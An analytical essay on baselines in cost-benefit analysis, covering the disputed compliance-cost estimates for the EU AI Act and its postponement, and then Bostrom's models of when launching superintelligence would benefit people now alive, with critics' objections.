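The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before the proposal, the Commission paid for an estimate of compliance costs. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated how much time and money each of five requirements would take for a hypothetical average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The Commission used their figures in its own impact assessment but left two of the five requirements out of its total.

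| Requirement | Cost per system | The Commission's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out, as a running cost for the user |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out, because companies need a product that works anyway |

All five add up to €29,277, or 17.22% of the cost of the system. The three that the Commission counted come to €10,780. The Commission then took off about a third for work that companies would do even without the law, which left €6,000 to €7,000. It called this roughly 4–5% of development costs, although it is nearer 3.5–4%. It applied its percentage to a forecast of €65 billion of AI investment in 2025, assumed that 5% to 15% of systems are high-risk, and arrived at a cost of €100 million to €500 million a year,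 plus about €100 million for verification.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, started from the same research but estimated a far higher cost. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller estimated that the annual cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025, excluding lost productivity and the departure of entrepreneurs.

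Some of the people who had produced the 17% figure disputed how Mueller used it. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the support study, suggests that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by the highest forecast of total AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The arithmetic fits, since that forecast adds up to about €182 billion and 17.22% of it is €31.3 billion. CEPS objected that the requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the study had assumed to be 10% of the total, and that the 17% applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements.

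Both complaints fit into one formula. If *I* is investment in AI, *k* the overhead for a company starting from nothing, *h* the share of systems the law covers and *s* the share of the compliance work that companies would do anyway, the cost of the law is

$$C = k \, I \, h \, (1 - s)$$

With *k* at 17.22% and *I* at €182 billion, the five-year cost in billions of euros is:

| Work done anyway (*s*) | All AI covered | 35% covered | 10% covered |
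|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 11.0 | 3.1 |
| 23%, the study's average | 24.2 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 15.7 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Mueller's total is in the top left corner, and the study's assumptions give the €2.4 billion on the right. Most of the gap comes from coverage, a disagreement about what the law says rather than about the baseline. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that sectors making up as much as 35% of the European economy were exposed. Even if he were right about the 35%, his method would give €11 billion. CEPS also thinks 35% is too high, because the proposal listed particular uses within each sector. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not every program a school might buy.

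The investment forecast is part of the baseline too, but it attracted much less attention. Renda and colleagues also used a lower forecast, which reduced the estimated five-year cost for high-risk systems from €2.4 billion to €1.0 billion. The Act entered into force only in August 2024, and its high-risk requirements were not due to apply before August 2026. So apart from early preparation, hardly any of the disputed costs fell within the five years the two sides had chosen.

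The €31 billion figure has persisted anyway. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* uses it in the headline, although the article gives an estimate of €3.3 billion a year from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. That estimate happens to match the support study's high estimate for the whole world in 2025. The study's estimate for the EU was €0.7 billion.

### What companies would have done anyway

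The study's value for *s* is less well supported than its precision suggests. Renda and colleagues had no survey of what companies were already doing. They ranked 17 sectors by how heavily each used data, reasoning that a sector experienced with data-protection law would be better prepared for an AI law. They assumed that the IT industry, which ranked highest, would avoid half of the compliance cost and that transport would avoid about 6%.

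On average this saved companies 9% at first and 36% by 2025. The saving grows because the researchers, who expected the law to pass in 2022, assumed that companies would learn as they got used to it. More than half of the increase comes in 2025 alone. Learning lowers the cost of complying, so it belongs in the cost estimate, but companies wouldn't have done this learning without the law. If the saving had stayed at 9%, covering all AI in 2025 would have cost about €10.4 billion instead of €7.3 billion.

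The Commission was right to allow for work that companies would do anyway, but this complicates its case. It said that without a new law the risks from AI "would remain unaddressed", yet when it estimated the costs it said that companies would take a number of the required measures by themselves. In his exchange with the Commission in Tech Monitor, Mueller replied that if companies comply anyway, "surely that undermines the need for the law". The Commission answered that people's safety and fundamental rights can't depend on the goodwill of companies.

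In a hypothetical example, 1,000 high-risk systems each cost €10,000 to bring into compliance, and each system that complies causes €15,000 less harm.

| Baseline | Cost of the law | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody complies without the law | €10 million | €15 million |
| 70% comply without the law | €3 million | €4.5 million |

The law's benefits exceed its costs by the same ratio in both rows. A supporter who takes the cost from the second row and the benefit from the first can make the law seem to return five times what it costs, while an opponent who does the reverse can make it seem to lose money. This is why OMB insisted in 2023 on a single baseline. It also warned that when an agency predicts large effects in its introduction to a rule but finds small ones in its analysis, it may be using different baselines in the two.

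The Commission never estimated the avoided harm in euros, so it didn't make this mistake in its calculations. It can also defend much of what it wrote. Companies have a commercial reason to make software accurate, because their customers will notice if it isn't, but they have much less reason to protect people who aren't their customers. The Commission's own example is recruitment software that might be profitable only if the seller doesn't have to stop it discriminating against women. So companies may well do the robustness work without being required to and neglect the other requirements, in which case the law's remaining costs and benefits both come from the requirements they neglect. Mueller's objection is a good argument against counting benefits from the robustness requirement, but it doesn't apply to the others.

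An average can also hide the cost to a company that has no quality management system, the internal procedures for checking a product. The support study estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. The top setup figure plus one year's running cost comes to about €400,000, the amount Mueller said a small business could face. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left these systems out because most companies making AI already had them, and thought that including them would be misleading. But leaving them out understates the cost to a new company without one. *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) points out that the Commission excluded some categories of cost that the study had included, so the Commission's figures and the study's should be treated as separate sources.

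### Who else would prevent the harm

The benefit of a law is the harm it prevents that would otherwise have happened, so the baseline must include the harm that courts already prevent. Mueller argued that there was no urgent need to regulate because European law already forbids discrimination. The Commission answered that a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that a program was involved, and would struggle to prove discrimination if she did. Courts therefore count for more in the baseline when the harm is a car crash than when it is a biased ranking.

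Insurers might also demand testing before they cover an AI product. But they pay out mainly when a claim succeeds, so they have little reason to worry about harms that victims can't detect. An analyst who counts courts and insurers as independent protections will overestimate their combined protection in the cases where a law would matter most. The baseline should also include companies' own safety frameworks, but with less weight, since a company can rewrite its framework at any time.

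Estimates of a law's costs and benefits also depend on what other governments do. The Commission expected that without an EU law, member states would pass their own, and companies would have to meet several sets of rules. Compared with that world, a single European law might save money. The estimates also depend on which law comes first. If California and the EU require the same test and companies apply it everywhere, the second law will seem to have no costs or benefits because companies will already be running the test.

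In 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency published an assessment of the economic costs and benefits of proposed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. It estimated that the rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. The benefits it could express in dollars came from less cybercrime, and it projected that they would grow from $1.5 billion in the first year to $66.3 billion in 2036.

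That is growth of close to 50% a year for about a decade. Audits are unlikely to become forty times as effective, so nearly all of the increase has to come from a baseline in which losses from cybercrime keep multiplying. A dynamic baseline is right here, but this one assumes that companies, banks and insurers would do little more to prevent losses even as they grew at that rate. If they did more, the benefit of the rules would be much smaller. The large figure also can't be used to judge the rules on automated decisions, because their main benefits, such as fairer treatment and more privacy, have no price in the assessment.

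The agency narrowed those rules in 2025. Its staff estimated that this would cut the first-year cost of the section on automated decisions from $834 million to $143 million. The $691 million saving is measured against the earlier draft, whose higher cost no business had ever paid.

### When a delay counts as a saving

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the AI Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, the requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment could start as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products as late as August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Commission said the digital package as a whole would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

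Savings of this kind are measured against the law in force. If the high-risk requirements cost companies €0.73 billion a year, the support study's high estimate for 2025, postponing all of them for 16 months would save about €0.97 billion. The delay would save nothing compared with a world in which the EU had never passed the Act. Obligations that were listed as a cost in the 2021 analysis thus produce a benefit in the later analysis when they are postponed. A government could in principle pass a burdensome law, suspend it before it took effect, and report a large saving.

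Both analyses are valid. A company that had budgeted for August 2026 is better off if the date moves, but it can't recover what it has already spent on preparing. If companies had already done a third of the work, and the delay didn't make them repeat it, the saving would be about €0.65 billion. The 2023 Circular told American agencies to separate money already spent from costs a delay can still avoid. The protection people lose during the delay is a cost of the postponement and has to be measured from the same baseline as the saving.

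Comparing the two sets of estimates also helps to check them. The Commission expected to save at least €225 million a year by extending simpler requirements, including simpler technical documentation, to more small and medium-sized companies. In 2021 it had estimated the total annual cost of the high-risk requirements at €100 million to €500 million. The AI market has grown since, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the saving from this one simplification would be nearly half of the old upper estimate, so either the law was going to cost more than the Commission first said or the simplification will save less than it expected.

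The American order that revoked the 2023 Circular gives agencies a further reason to count savings. It requires them to remove ten old regulations for each new one and to estimate the "total costs or savings" of each new or repealed regulation (Federal Register, 2025). A repeal can count as a saving even if the rule prevented more harm than it cost, because the estimate leaves out the harm prevented.

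### Present law as the starting point

The reasons for using present law as the baseline are mostly practical. Anyone can read the law in force, but an analyst has to imagine the world without it, and can imagine one that gives the answer they want. Mueller and the Commission could at least check each other's claims about what the proposal covered, but they had no similar way to settle what companies would do voluntarily. Present law is also the relevant baseline for someone deciding now on a postponement.

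The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the office within OMB that reviews regulations, made the best-known argument against treating existing law as neutral. His *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) discusses *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. On his reading, the judges took the existing distribution of wealth and rights as a natural starting point, so they saw changing it as interference and leaving it alone as doing nothing. But courts and legislatures had created that distribution too, through the law of property and contract. In 1937 the Court upheld a minimum wage for women and described the absence of one as in effect "a subsidy for unconscionable employers". The judges were now comparing wages with what workers needed to live on instead of with what the market paid.

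With AI too, the choice of baseline can change who seems to be imposing a cost on whom. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses an applicant and the law gives her no remedy, so she bears the loss. A duty to test the software imposes a cost on the lender if the baseline is present law, but if the baseline is a rule that people shouldn't suffer from untested software, the lack of that duty lets the lender pass a cost to her. Analysts who start from present law will record the lender's testing bill in euros but can easily overlook the applicant's loss, because it was there already.

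Sunstein's argument is strong against treating the status quo as an entitlement, but much weaker against using it as a point of measurement, because an analyst can calculate what a change would do without assuming that anyone deserves the present arrangement. The danger is in moving from measurement to entitlement, as when a minister says that a law "costs business €500 million" and expects the audience to conclude that business had a right to the money.

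Using present law as the baseline doesn't always favour the same side, either. In 2021 EU law had no general rules for AI, so the Commission had to show that adding some was worth the expense. The AI Act has been law since 2024, so anyone who wants to remove one of its requirements should have to show that the saving is worth more than the protection. The Commission could report how companies and the public would fare under the Digital Omnibus compared with both the Act as passed and no Act at all.

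## Whether to delay superintelligence: compared with what

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at almost everything, often compare its dangers with life as it is now. But if life continues as it is, everyone now alive will grow old and die, about 170,000 people each day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore rejects the popular analogy with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks his life for nothing. It instead compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

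Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about human extinction, adopts a "person-affecting" view in this paper, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He doesn't claim this view is correct, but he thinks it deserves some weight in a fuller judgement.

### Now, later or never

Bostrom's simplest model gives the average living person 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old is today, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

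$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom told a reader that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. It isn't a forecast of what medicine will achieve, though IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) put the long lifespans in its headline.

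The 97% limit also depends on comparing a launch now with no launch ever. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban with no time limit, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Most of the practical disagreement is about whether to launch now or later.

In this illustrative example, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,000 if it goes well. Launching it now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. If people wait ten years, a tenth of them die in the meantime, after five years on average.

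| Choice | Calculation | Expected years |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | | 40 |
| Launch now at 20% risk | 0.8 × 1,000 | 800 |
| Launch in ten years at 10% risk | 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (10 + 900) | about 820 |
| Launch in ten years at 15% risk | 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (10 + 850) | about 775 |

Launching now is easily better than never launching, but it is better than waiting ten years only if the risk would still be above about 12% after the wait. Anyone who cites the 40 years in the top row to defend an immediate launch has therefore answered only people who want a permanent ban.

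### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom's timing model weighs the same considerations continuously. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch, $m_1$ the rate after a successful one and *p* the risk of catastrophe at the time of launch. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

$$-\frac{dp}{dt} > m_0(1-p) - m_1$$

The left side is how fast safety research is reducing the risk. The right side is the rate at which people die before they can benefit, with a small correction because people are still living while they wait. Bostrom sets $m_0$ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. When the risk is 20%, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk falls by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year.

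He then adds further assumptions. The table gives his best waiting times if safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count years of life only | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount the future by 3% a year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also make life twice as good after a launch | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
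| Also value each extra year less than the last | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Waits are shorter if safety research is very fast, because the work is soon finished, but they can also be short if research is very slow, because waiting then achieves little.

Bostrom expects the pace of safety research to change once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, that system is five years away and safety research removes 5% of the risk a year until then. Once the system exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before slowing again. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause after the system arrives is about nine months. If people could also choose when it arrives, they would do best to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".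 The case for hurrying depends on his assumption that research is much more productive once the system exists, and he offers the rates as illustrations rather than measurements.

When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails, rather than launch on a fixed date. In the same scenario, but with the starting risk unknown, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%.

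Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, because nobody can simply set the date. A badly run pause could move the work to less careful countries or to the military, or harden into a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and spend its lead on safety, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. That also limits what one company's pause can achieve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that a laboratory that waits will have more computing power when it resumes, so a delay may change the pace of later development as well as its date.

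### How fast people die while they wait

The model's death rate is too high for short delays. At 2.5% a year, 22% of people now alive would die within ten years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, about 8% would die within ten years. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 years left, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die several decades from now. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, which makes the first years of waiting look about three times as deadly as they are.

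The best length of delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate. If the starting risk is 20% and 10% of the remaining risk is removed each year, Bostrom's model gives a wait of eight months at his death rate of 2.5% a year. At 1% a year, which allows for today's population growing older, the same formula gives between eight and nine years. His other models also use 2.5%, so their waits are probably too short as well, although in some of them waiting also postpones a better life.

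The correction matters when judging real proposals. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, which is a 12-year delay if it would otherwise arrive in 2028. Suppose safety research removes 10% of the risk a year. With Bostrom's death rate, a 12-year delay is best for existing people if the starting risk is about 66%. With a death rate of 1%, the starting risk need only be about 28%.

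Ordinary medicine could lower the death rate further. In the illustrative example, if better treatments halve deaths during the ten-year wait, waiting until the risk is 15% gives about 817 years, up from 775, so it now beats launching at once. The same progress hardly affects the comparison with never launching unless it also makes life enormously longer. If doctors could give people 1,000 years without superintelligence, existing people would have little reason to risk launching it for the same lifespan.

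Bostrom agrees that medical progress would lengthen the best wait. He thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years. He also models a fall in the death rate to 1/1,400 when the finished system becomes available. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50%, this extends the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate.

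In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely medical progress is. The criticism is fair, since the main tables assume no medical progress. Another reader, quetzal_rainbow, proposed cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal timeline. He thought there was a decent chance that existing preservation methods work, but noted that hardly anybody uses them and that longevity research has been slow.

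### Money and extra years

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk people should accept if AI mainly makes them richer. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. A planner decides how long to use it before switching it off for good.

Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year, and that one more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing everything. Another year of AI is therefore worthwhile until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

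How soon they reach that point depends on the shape of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner then uses AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Suppose instead that utility flattens faster, following

$$u(c) = \bar{u} - \frac{1}{c}$$

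where *c* is consumption and $\bar{u}$ is a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. The planner now stops after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. If the risk were 2% a year, the planner would never start under either assumption.

With the flatter curve, even unlimited consumption would raise a person's yearly well-being by only a sixth, from 6 to 7 in units where today's consumption is 1. That gain would justify a one-time extinction risk of about 14% if people would otherwise never get richer, but only about 7% if they would grow 2% richer each year without AI and discount the future by 2% a year. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extends Jones's model to include growth without AI.

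Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. When Jones assumes AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable one-off risk under the flatter curves rises to about 25–30%. A simplified calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose people discount each future year by 1% for impatience and another 1% for the chance of dying. A steady stream of good years is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years, so people would break even at a 25% risk.

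Bostrom's limits on acceptable risk are much higher than Jones's, largely because he assumes that superintelligence cuts the death rate by 97% instead of by half. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but only modest medical progress should accept far less risk than his main tables suggest.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom remarks that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Without superintelligence, everyone now alive would eventually die, but humanity would continue because people would go on having children. A person-affecting calculation leaves these children out, so the only loss it counts from extinction is the years of life that people now alive would lose.

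In 2003, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. Every second of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would lose all the lives possible over the billions of years that the opportunity will last. He calculated that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He also noted that someone who cares only about existing people has a stronger reason to hurry.

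Counting a small number of future generations is enough to change the answer. In the illustrative example, if we wait ten years to reduce the risk from 20% to 15%, each living person loses about 25 expected years of life, but the chance that future generations exist rises by five percentage points. Waiting is better if those generations are worth more than about 510 years of life for each person alive today, or roughly seven generations as large as the present one. With about fifty such generations, never launching would also be better than launching now, assuming that humanity survives and lives equally well without superintelligence.

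However, humanity might not survive without superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, so building it as soon as this could be done with great care would minimize the total risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with the others. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs AI risk against other risks much as Bostrom's timing model does, but uses the yearly risk of extinction from other causes in place of the death rate. If that yearly risk is 0.1%, an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting about 29 years, by which time the AI risk is below 1%.

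Oliver Habryka, the head of LessWrong, objected most strongly to leaving future people out. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they serve their existing citizens than as if they weigh all possible future people equally. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

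Habryka has the stronger argument, because even moderate concern for the future changes the recommendation. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the model and calculated how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years. So someone can reject the astronomical numbers, which make everyone alive today count for almost nothing, and still favour a much longer wait.

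### Who chooses the operation

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom measures the interests of the living by counting healthy years, which leaves out most of a set of common preferences. People want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He left the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis that he might never write. For many people, that wish may matter more than the other two.

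Another commenter, cousin_it, disputed the assumption that death is the worst outcome. If a few powerful people controlled superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose, in the illustrative example, that half of all failures lead to 1,000 years so bad that each year counts as minus one. Launching now is then worth 700 years instead of 800, and waiting until the risk is 15% is worth about 707. Waiting is therefore slightly better under this assumption, but clearly worse if every failure is a quick death.

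A patient who chooses surgery also risks only his own life, whereas a launch puts everyone at risk on the same day. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict. If an 85-year-old has an even chance of surviving the next ten years, he should prefer a launch now to one in ten years, even if waiting would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. A child with a 99% chance of surviving those years should prefer to wait even if the risk falls only to 15%. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

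Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. When Kulveit raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice no matter who should make it. That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but an average gain in life expectancy doesn't entitle a developer to take the risk on behalf of people who would refuse it.
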